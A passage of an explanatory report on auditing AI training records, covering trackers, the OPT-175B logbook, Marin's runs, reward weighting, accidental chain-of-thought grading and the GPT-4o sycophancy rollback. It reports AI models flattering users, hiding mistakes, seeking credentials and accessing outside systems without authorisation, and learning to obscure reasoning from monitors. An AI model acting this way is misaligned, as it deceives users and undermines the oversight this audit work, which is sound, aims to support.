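A tracker starts a record when a line in the training code calls it. It collects some information automatically, and the engineer's code has to supply the rest. Weights & Biases' *REA Group Onboarding Guide*, written for a customer of this popular tracker, lists the automatic items as software library versions, hardware, system measurements and the state of Git, the program most engineers use to store successive versions of their code.

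| Content | How it gets into the tracker | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Times, status and user | Automatically | Several people may share one account |
| Software versions and hardware | Automatically | Someone may have changed the machine's settings by hand |
| Code version | Usually automatically | Engineers may have edited the code since they last saved a version |
| Hyperparameters and random seed | The engineer's code passes them on | A setting that the code doesn't pass on is missing |
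| Loss and test scores | The engineer's code logs them | The engineer chooses what to measure |
| Checkpoints and other outputs | The engineer's code saves or links them | The file may have moved |

Even automatic tracking can miss the code version. According to Weights & Biases' *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?*, the tracker records the identifier of the latest commit (a saved version of the code) only if the engineer starts the script inside a folder that Git manages. An older version of MLflow, a free tracker, recorded the commit only for code packaged in MLflow's own project format.

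A tracker also doesn't record why anyone chose a setting, unless someone writes the reason down. If an engineer starts a run without switching the tracker on, the run has no entry. The computing centre's scheduler would still list the job, so an auditor should compare the scheduler's list with the tracker's.

Restarts complicate that comparison. One run may span several processes, and developers have to decide how to track them, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes. Apertus jobs lasted up to 48 hours, so a 90-day run would need at least 45 jobs, which a tracker could show as one run or as separate runs.

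### Tracing a released model

Suppose an invented company called Northlake releases a model called Heron. An auditor could work backwards from the released file:

1. The auditor calculates the hash of the released weights and looks it up in Northlake's list of checkpoints. It matches step 6,000 of run ft-212.
2. The tracker's entry for ft-212 contains the configuration, the code commit and the account that started the run. It also identifies the parent checkpoint, the weights that the run started from, as step 410,000 of run pt-88.
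3. The entry for pt-88 has no parent, so its log should begin with the high loss of an untrained model.
4. The release form has the same hash as the released file, and the signature of the manager who approved it.

If any of these links is broken, the auditor has only the developer's word for what lies beyond it.

| Broken link | Possible innocent cause | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The released weights match no checkpoint | Northlake converted the file to another format | Whether an unlisted run changed the model |
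| Run ft-212 has no code commit | An engineer started it outside a Git folder | Which code trained the model |
| Run pt-88 is missing | It took place before Northlake adopted the tracker | Whether Heron started from another company's model |
| The release form has a different hash | Staff fixed a fault after the manager signed | Whether anyone approved the released version |

The auditor can sometimes repair a link. If Northlake says it converted the file, it can repeat the conversion from the checkpoint while the auditor watches, and the hashes should then match.

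### The OPT-175B logbook

In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with a 114-page logbook by the engineers who kept its training running. Such documents are rare. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) listed public accounts of this kind for only six large training efforts, all from 2021 to 2023.

The model's own paper already describes many of the problems. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures, and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also cut the gradient-norm limit from 1.0 to 0.3, and tried a simpler optimiser before going back to the original.

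The engineers planned to raise the learning rate for 2,000 steps and then lower it linearly to a tenth of its peak, but they changed the rate several times during the run. The original configuration file would therefore be a poor guide to what happened, and an auditor would need the configuration after every restart.

The logbook adds the history of particular decisions and failures, whereas the paper gives only totals for hardware failures. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quotes entries such as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", which ties a hardware failure to one numbered restart. A forum user replying to nharada quoted another entry, in which an engineer wrote that the cloud provider had accidentally deleted the entire cluster.

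The logbook also covers attempts before the final run. According to the course notes, a bug in the code that split the model across processors wasted some early tuning runs. The team later abandoned run 11, its first attempt at full scale, and started the series numbered 12. Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, took notes at a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the project's engineers, and counted about ten false starts in the month before run 11. He also recorded that the team switched the model's activation function from GELU to ReLU, while the paper's description of the set-up mentions only ReLU. Teague's notes are unofficial and contain at least one error, giving the amount of training text as 300 million tokens instead of 300 billion.

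Outsiders can also use the published records to check how long training took. A web page called *OPT-175B* dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, although Zhang gave the length as 56. At the reported speed of 147 teraFLOP/s per processor, training would take about 33 days without interruption. The page therefore puts the share of time the job was running at 52% to 59%. The true share may be higher, because Zhang and colleagues give that speed as a maximum.

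Even so, the logbook doesn't record the reason for every choice. According to Teague's notes, the team had no formal process for experiments and made most decisions by debating them. Unless someone wrote the arguments down, an auditor would have to interview the engineers.

### A more recent open run

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, trained in 2025, has clearer links between its records. Marin's page for the model links to the code, a written retrospective and the Weights & Biases logs. The lab also says that it records all its experiments as issues, which are public discussion pages on the code-hosting site GitHub. With the retrospective, a reader can reconstruct this family tree:

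| Training | Parent checkpoint | Tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | None | 2.679 trillion | Kept |
| Attempts to fix unstable loss | Original design, step 80,000 | About 0.02 trillion | Discarded |
| Revised design | Original design, step 80,000 | 2.684 trillion | Kept |
| First final stage, "Bison" | Revised design, step 160,000 | 1.074 trillion | Abandoned |
| Second final stage, "Mantis" | Revised design, step 160,000 | 1.074 trillion | Released |

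The training stages that led directly to the released model used about 6.4 trillion tokens, but the team trained on about 7.5 trillion in all. An auditor with records of only those stages could not account for the rest of the computing time.

The retrospective also explains changes that might otherwise look odd. At step 18,500, the team cut the batch size from 8,192 passages to 7,680, which is divisible by three, because it had gone from four groups of processors to three as spare capacity ran out. About 2,500 steps later, it moved the run to processors it had reserved and restored the old batch size.

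According to the retrospective, Marin added a filter at about step 72,200 to limit unusually large updates to the weights, then accidentally switched it off between about steps 74,000 and 80,000. The team thinks this may have worsened the instability. An auditor who read only the engineers' plan to add the filter might assume that it had stayed on.

Marin's records still have some confusing links. The Mantis run's name contains 1529, the issue number of the abandoned Bison attempt. The retrospective gives Mantis's own issue number as 1581 in two places and 1681 in another. People can resolve these inconsistencies by reading the pages, but an automated check that relied on the numbers could link the released model to the wrong experiment.

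Even in public projects, Weights & Biases doesn't show external users the code commit or the command that started a run. Someone reading Marin's public logs may therefore have to get the exact code version from another source.

### What all the runs show together

A developer's final run may account for a small part of its experiments. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says that the research before a final run can take ten times as much computing as the run itself. An auditor who sees only the final run can't tell what the developer tried and rejected.

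An abandoned attempt sometimes explains the design of the next one. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model whose pre-training cost about $4,765 and finished without a restart. The developers had lost the final checkpoint of an earlier model when its machine shut itself down, so they planned the new run to lose at most a few hours of work if this happened again. The new run's log alone would not show that earlier loss.

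Other abandoned attempts could bear directly on safety. If a developer trained a version that misled its testers, then changed the training data and trained again, the records of the second run might not show the first result. The auditor would want to know about that result, because the change might have hidden the behaviour without removing it.

The full set of runs also helps an auditor detect selective reporting. With the standard prompt, Marin's Bison model scored unexpectedly low on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. It did much better with a different prompt format. The contaminated mathematics data set caused the difference, because it included GSM8K test questions in that second format. A less scrupulous developer could have published only the better score, but Marin disclosed the problem. When Marin repeated the final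 stage, the score with the standard prompt rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

Repeated tuning against a benchmark is harder to spot, because each result may be genuine. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests them on a benchmark with 500 questions. If the scores vary independently, a typical score will be within about 2 points of 70%, but the best of the 20 will average about 74%. A developer that reports only the best version can therefore show an improvement that is entirely due to luck. The auditor should ask how many versions the developer tested on the benchmark, and retest the chosen one on new questions.

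To do this, the auditor needs a complete list of runs, and a list prepared for readers may leave some out. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, for example, is a hand-edited list that includes only experiments with at least one run or report. Ordinary exports can also be incomplete. In Databricks' version of MLflow, the simplest download contains at most 100 runs, and users can filter for either active or deleted runs. An auditor who receives a file with exactly 100 runs should ask whether there were more, and every auditor should ask about deleted runs.

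### Where tracker evidence fails

Databricks' *Track model development using MLflow* notes that training often involves random choices, so runs with the same starting conditions can produce different results. Fixing the random seed removes some of this variation, but processors can still round numbers differently or add them in a different order. A matching configuration is therefore evidence that two runs used the same method, but it doesn't prove that they produced the same weights.

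The recorded configuration may also be wrong. If an engineer types a learning rate into the tracker separately from the training code, the value in the tracker can differ from the one in the code. The auditor should compare the tracker's value with the learning rate logged during training, and run the recorded code for a few steps to see whether it starts with the settings in the configuration.

Research code can change every day, and a long run may use many versions of it. The OPT team moved to a newer version of a major software library partway through training. A run record that lists only one commit would not show this change. Engineers sometimes also test a quick edit without committing it to Git, so the latest commit differs slightly from the code they ran. Developers can reduce both problems by recording the commit and any uncommitted edits at every restart.

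People with the right permissions may be able to change or delete tracker entries after a run. Signed and dated copies would make this harder to hide, especially if somebody outside the training team kept them.

### When AI agents run the experiments

Developers can also have AI agents choose settings, start runs and decide what to try next. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), which describes agents that train other language models, the agent has instructions to add an entry to a log after each completed round. The entry includes:

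- what the agent was working on, and whether the round succeeded, failed or got stuck
- why it tried this experiment
- which papers, data sets or notes it consulted
- the method and training settings
- how it tested the result.

This log is meant to include more explanation than an ordinary tracker collects, and it has room for failures. But the agent writes down its reason after the round, when it may already know the result, so the reason could be a justification made up afterward. The log is also a plain text file, so an agent that can add entries can probably change old ones unless the developer restricts its access.

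An auditor would have better evidence if the agent had to record its reason and planned settings before each run, in a place where it couldn't edit them later. The tracker should separately collect the settings used and the results. If the two records disagreed, the auditor could look at the commands the agent had issued.

Agents also make it harder to tell who was responsible for a run. The tracker's user field might contain the agent's own account, or that of an engineer who was not working when the run started. The record should name the person who gave the agent its task and anyone who approved a change to its limits. It should also include every round of testing, because an agent can test hundreds of settings overnight and so tune a model to a benchmark much faster than a person can.

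## Post-training records of preference data, reward models and graders

To audit post-training, an auditor needs the training text, the scores the developer gave it and the rules behind those scores. Pre-training is usually one long run on existing text, but post-training is a series of shorter runs, and in some of them the model writes its own training data during the run. An auditor can't rebuild that data from a list of sources. The scores and rules are needed because the same answer can become more likely under one scoring rule and less likely under another.

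### The records from each stage

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The developer can keep the examples, the instructions given to their writers and the rules for filtering them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, warns that examples that each look harmless can have a bad effect together. For example, if the data contains too many refusals and too few helpful answers on similar topics, the model may start refusing reasonable requests, even if every refusal in the data was right. An auditor should therefore read some of the examples and also count how many are in each category.

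Many developers then collect preference comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one or scores each. If models wrote the answers and people judged them, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* counts the data as both human-made and model-generated. The record should therefore identify the model that wrote each answer, the person or model that judged it, and the judge's instructions.

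The instructions given to raters can change during a project. *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, an account in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai of an investigation by 404 Media, describes people paid to rate ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. Some criteria discouraged flattery, misplaced emojis and claims to human feelings. One rater said the instructions changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile. An auditor who had only the latest version might think a rater was careless when that rater had followed an earlier version.

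A reward model, trained to imitate these choices, gives each answer a score r. A common formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Two versions of a reward model can therefore use different scales, and an auditor needs to know which version produced each score. If the developer kept the reward model's weights, the auditor can also run it on new pairs, such as the same answer with and without a compliment to the user. The Apertus team used a ready-made reward model, so an auditor who wanted to see the human choices behind it would have to ask the people who built it.

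In reinforcement learning, each task comes with an environment, which includes the instructions, the tools the model may use and the grader. The records are the environment's code, the grader's code or instructions, the scores and the rollouts. An auditor who has the grader's code and a saved rollout can rerun the grader and check whether it gives the logged score.

Training environments often contain mistakes, such as a grader that gives full marks to a program that doesn't work. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its environments for such flaws and for graders that contradicted the task instructions. It found and fixed many problems, but it hasn't measured how well the check works and says that some faulty environments got through. An auditor could ask for a list of the faults found later and the number of rollouts the model had trained on before each fault was found.

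### How one weight can reverse the result

Developers often add several rewards together and give each a weight. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A points out the flaw, and answer B praises the plan. One grader scores accuracy, and a reward model scores how much the user would like the answer. The total is:

total = accuracy + w × approval

| | Accuracy | Approval | Total when w = 0.5 | Total when w = 1.5 |
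|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average for the same prompt. When w is 0.5, A is 0.10 above average and B is 0.10 below, so training makes answers like A more likely. When w is 1.5, B is above average and A is below, so the model learns to praise bad plans. The ranking switches at w = 1, where both answers total 1.30.

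The prompts, answers, grader and reward model are the same in both cases, so their hashes would match. An auditor would find the change in the configuration file if the developer kept every version with its date. The auditor could also work it out from the separate scores. If the log has a total of 1.50 for answer A, with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, the weight on approval must have been 1.5.

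A log with only the totals would be misleading. The average reward rises from 1.00 to 1.60 although the answers haven't changed, so someone looking at the reward curve might think the model had improved.

The configuration file alone isn't enough either. If the developer left the weight at 0.5 but installed a new reward model whose scores were three times as large, the totals would be the same as with the old model at a weight of 1.5. To find out whether anyone intended the change, the auditor would need the decision notes. The same questions came up in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

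### Whether graders saw the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. If a grader can read the reasoning and penalizes such signs, the model may learn to leave them out while behaving just as badly. Some developers therefore say they keep the reasoning away from graders. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had still not trained on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

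To check a claim like this, the auditor has to find out what the graders received during training. Testing the finished model can't confirm the claim, because harmless-looking reasoning could come from a well-behaved model or from one that has learned what not to write.

At least two developers have found that their graders received models' reasoning by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also received the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided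 whether to prevent this. An auditor checking a claim that a developer has continued a practice should therefore ask when the practice began.

OpenAI found its own errors later in 2026, after it built an automatic detector for this kind of grading and ran it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* puts the affected grader's share at 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer couldn't tell whether this was 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or only of the part that contained the fault.

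Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error, if the reader knew what to look for. Calculating the odds the same way as for random chip inspections supports this.

| Error | Share affected | Chance that 100 inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, larger error | about 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
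| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic, smaller error | under 0.01% | under 1% | at least 30,000 |

These odds apply only if the developer saved exactly what it sent to the grader. A saved rollout contains the reasoning whether or not the grader saw it, so rollouts alone can't show what the grader saw. The sample also has to cover every kind of task. A reader's comment on the Redwood post quotes a statement that the error was confined to using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. An auditor who sampled only coding tasks would have missed it.

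Redwood Research also suggests a test in which software could change only the reasoning in saved rollouts and grade them again, on a large scale. If the scores changed by more than they do when the grader scores the same text twice, the grader must have had access to the reasoning. The developer would need to have kept both the grader and the code that prepares its input. Redwood guesses that a reliable process for catching such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

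### How much harm the mistake did

The exposure's effect on the model is harder to determine. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI had graders score rollouts with and without the reasoning, and saw no clear difference. OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can detect problems from the model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI reran the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure.

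The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that there was probably little damage, but noted that these tests could have missed a small effect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader had marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million rollouts (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). In a run of 100 million rollouts, the model would still have been penalized 1,500 times for mentioning it. Whether that is enough to change a model depends partly on the total amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI left out as commercially sensitive. An auditor should ask for the number of affected rollouts as well as the percentage.

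A complete record of grader inputs can confirm that no grader saw a model's reasoning, but that rules out only one cause of misleading reasoning. Another is that penalising a model's answers may also change its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment that penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its answer, then checked whether the word also became rarer in the reasoning. Redwood Research says other work has observed this kind of spillover. Models can also inherit misleading reasoning when developers fine-tune them on text from earlier models.

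### OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue such a run. The company wants this documentation to become a safety case, meaning a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. It describes this as a long-term aim because nobody can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

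The Indian Express reports that the guidelines recommend keeping records of what AI agents do in write-once storage, which lets software add a file but not alter it afterwards. 卜淑情 writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the recommendation covers all reinforcement learning, testing and internal use. Such storage would prevent people and agents from editing a rollout after it is saved. It can't show that every rollout was saved, so an auditor should compare the number of files with the number of attempts in the training log.

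Under the same guidelines, AI agents should look for faulty environments and repair them, people should review data sets by hand, and automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. A review would be more useful to an auditor if the developer kept each environment as it was before repair, because the auditor can't tell from the corrected version what an earlier model learned from the faulty one.

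IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* recommends that developers be able to trace everything they used a model for, including writing training data and grading other models, if it turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions. For grading, this means recording the grader's exact version with every score. Otherwise, a developer that found a fault in one grader wouldn't know which of its models had learned from that grader's scores.

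Each safety case should come with a dissent report, in which another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument and the training team has to reply. The report could preserve objections that might otherwise be lost in chat threads. Auditors should get enough access to check the contents. OpenAI was still implementing the recommendations in September. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

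According to thezvi's November 2026 blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the testing group Apollo Research plans to assess several claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers. OpenAI has said it will provide relevant training data, checkpoints and records of its interventions during training. These are the right kinds of records, since tests of the finished model can't settle this claim.

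### What OpenAI found in its training records

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected model behaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026) say in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that models hid mistakes, sought credentials without permission, put files on the public internet, and communicated between training environments that were meant to be separate. The company now aims to report straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve.

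Some of the reports include rates. During long tasks, a model may summarise its work so that it can continue from the summary. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI detected instructions to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. An auditor would have to check that the monitor and the mix of tasks were the same before treating this as an eightfold improvement. OpenAI also warned that the six reports don't indicate how often its models misbehave overall, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

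The delays between incidents and their discovery can help developers decide how long to keep rollouts. One incident on 15 May 2026 was discovered ten days later, and another on 18 July was discovered after 22 days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates an unauthorised upload to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says OpenAI discovered what appears to be the same case on 25 May 2026. If so, the delay was about seven months, and a developer that deleted its rollouts after 90 days would have lost the evidence.

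If communication between environments lets one rollout use information from another, its score doesn't measure what the model could do alone. An auditor might not notice this from a single rollout and would need to compare it with others from the same period, or look at the logs of any systems the rollouts shared.

### What to keep when there are too many rollouts

Rollouts are expensive to store and may contain personal data that a developer has reason to delete. Developers seldom say how many they keep, but it may be more than outsiders assume. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, including records from reinforcement-learning environments, for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

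Anthropic's first search was much smaller. To find cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems without authorisation, it scanned about 141,000 records from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The search missed a fourth incident in stored records that Anthropic had left out because it did not realise those tests also had internet access. In the wider search, an initial scan picked out 9.2 million records for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

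A developer that can't keep every rollout should keep all those its monitors flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. If an auditor reads 3,000 rollouts from that sample and finds no example of a behaviour, they can be about 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged rollouts, assuming they would have recognised it. A sample of this size could rule out common behaviour, but not something rare and serious. The developer must also draw the sample without regard to the scores, because if it kept only successful attempts, the auditor couldn't see what the graders had discouraged.

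One random sample across the whole run could miss small environments or short periods. It would make sense to take a minimum number of rollouts from each environment, and extra rollouts from the final steps because Anthropic's smaller error was concentrated near the end of training. For each rollout, the developer should save the exact input to every grader, the separate scores, the weights and the software versions. An auditor could then recalculate the reward and compare it with the one in the training log.

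## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later explained what it had changed in post-training and why it had launched the update despite some testers' doubts. Journalists have since interviewed people who worked on the update, and their account differs from the company's on a few points that matter to an auditor.

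### The sequence of events

OpenAI explained the rollback in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and came out on 29 April. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gives most of the dates below. The versions' internal names come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

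- Late March: OpenAI releases a version of GPT-4o known internally as GG.
- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts to roll out its successor, HH, and finishes on Friday.
- The weekend: users complain about absurd praise. One asks, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" is a good business idea, and ChatGPT replies that it "has potential".
- Sunday 27 April: OpenAI decides to withdraw HH. Late that night, it edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery.
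- Monday 28 April: OpenAI starts moving users back to GG, which takes around 24 hours.

HH was therefore the default for about four days, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Outsiders could tell that the model's sycophancy was a fault because OpenAI had already published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document has an entire section against sycophancy. Without the Model Spec, OpenAI could have presented the new personality as a matter of taste.

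### The causes OpenAI gave

In the first post, OpenAI blamed a single mistake, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it described combining several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measured or how much influence it lost.

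OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post describes an experiment that isolates the cause. Even with only three changes, testing each one alone would leave the three pairs and the full set untested. An auditor could ask OpenAI to repeat the post-training without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and see whether the flattery went away. To do this, OpenAI would need to have kept the starting checkpoint, the training data, the graders and the weight of each reward.

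### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally had good results. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model would help with deliberate misuse. None of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

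The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just used the same ratings as a reward in training. A model that had learned to flatter users would probably do well on such a test.

OpenAI also had experienced staff try the model by hand, and some said it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. OpenAI launched it because the user signals were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call".

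If these statements are accurate, OpenAI should have had a record behind each of them. It published none of those records with its posts.

| OpenAI's statement | Record that should lie behind it | What outsiders have seen or heard |
|---|---|---|
| It added a reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Post-training configuration, with the weight of each reward | No public copy |
| The changes weakened the primary reward | Separate scores from each reward during training | No public copy; reporters have a description of the cause |
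| Each change looked good alone | Tracker entries and test scores for each trial | No public copy |
| Offline tests looked good | Prompts, answers and scores for HH | No public copy |
| Users in the A/B test liked it | Number of users, their ratings and how often they came back | Four employees described the result to reporters |
| Some testers felt that something was off | Testers' notes and messages | Employees described these concerns to reporters |
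| No release test tracked sycophancy | List of required tests in April 2025 | No public copy |
| Positive user signals decided the launch | Minutes, messages and the final approval | Reporters have described the outcome, but not who approved it |
| OpenAI edited the system prompt, then restored the earlier version | Prompt history, and logs of which version answered each user | A hacker claimed to have extracted HH's prompt, according to Fortune |

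### Where journalists' accounts differ

The New York Times account supports OpenAI's on the main cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined HH after the launch and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two accounts also agree that OpenAI put user metrics ahead of the testers' impressions.

Four employees told the reporters that people using HH were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. By then, the product team treated the return rate as an important measure of success. A spokesperson said OpenAI pays attention to it because it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people may also return because they have become dependent on the chatbot, and the rate alone doesn't show why they return.

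HH may also have been trained on another kind of user feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. OpenAI's second post mentions side-by-side comparisons only as a way to test updates. The Decoder doesn't link this data to HH, so an auditor would need the list of rewards used for that update to check whether the data was included.

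The two accounts conflict over how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

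Both accounts could be literally true if staff discussed sycophancy in the channel but nobody entered it in the formal test results. In the article's order of events, the channel came before the launch. An auditor could confirm this from the date of the channel's first message, then check who had joined by the time of the decision.

OpenAI's description of the rollback also omits that the restored version, GG, was not one it considered free of sycophancy. It told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced behavior", and GG may well have been more balanced than HH. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the Times reports that these included GG. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

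Some employees spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Readers can't compare the employees' recollections with the original messages, so the Times account is useful mainly as a guide to which records an auditor should request.

### What the lawsuits have added

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits over psychological harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints from October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. They have not established their allegations in court (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*,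 2026).

Plaintiffs usually write a complaint before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, so they depend heavily on public material. In the Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief".

Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) shows why it matters which model version a person used. Alice Carrier's mother sued after her daughter died by suicide in July 2025, aged 24. Her lawyers allege that the April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and quote OpenAI's statement that it withdrew the update because of "overly agreeable responses". Their first example is a reply from 21 April, in which the chatbot took the daughter's side in a family dispute without having the context.

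That was three days before OpenAI says the rollout began. Unless Carrier was in the A/B test, an earlier version probably wrote the reply. This would be consistent with the claim that GG was already sycophantic, although one reply is weak evidence. Carrier died more than two months after OpenAI withdrew HH, and her mother's lawyers say the company made several more updates in that time. An auditor would need OpenAI's serving logs to find out which version wrote each reply, and the test results and launch decisions for every version to find out what OpenAI knew about each one.

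Investigators may get some of these records. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The subpoena demands details about sycophancy and records on how the company keeps users engaged.

Legal discovery can also make internal messages public. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) describes evidence, unsealed in a copyright case, that OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that their products could replace journalism. Messages from the Slack channel on sycophancy could become public the same way, if OpenAI still has them.

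### Why the decision record matters

With HH's weights, an auditor could test the model and confirm that it was sycophantic. The separate reward scores might show how it became that way. A loss curve probably wouldn't reveal the problem, and a reward curve might even make HH look like an improvement.

None of these records would show that staff had raised doubts and the company had launched anyway. An auditor would need the testers' notes, the messages about them and the final approval to establish that. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the outline of this decision. If it had published only the technical causes, readers could have concluded that nobody had noticed a problem before the launch.

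Hindsight can make a warning look clearer than it was, because testers may have doubts about every update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so an auditor could compare the notes on HH with those on earlier versions. The decision to overrule the testers would look more reasonable if they had been just as uneasy about updates that caused no trouble, and less reasonable if their reaction to HH was unusual.

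### Could lawsuits discourage this kind of disclosure?

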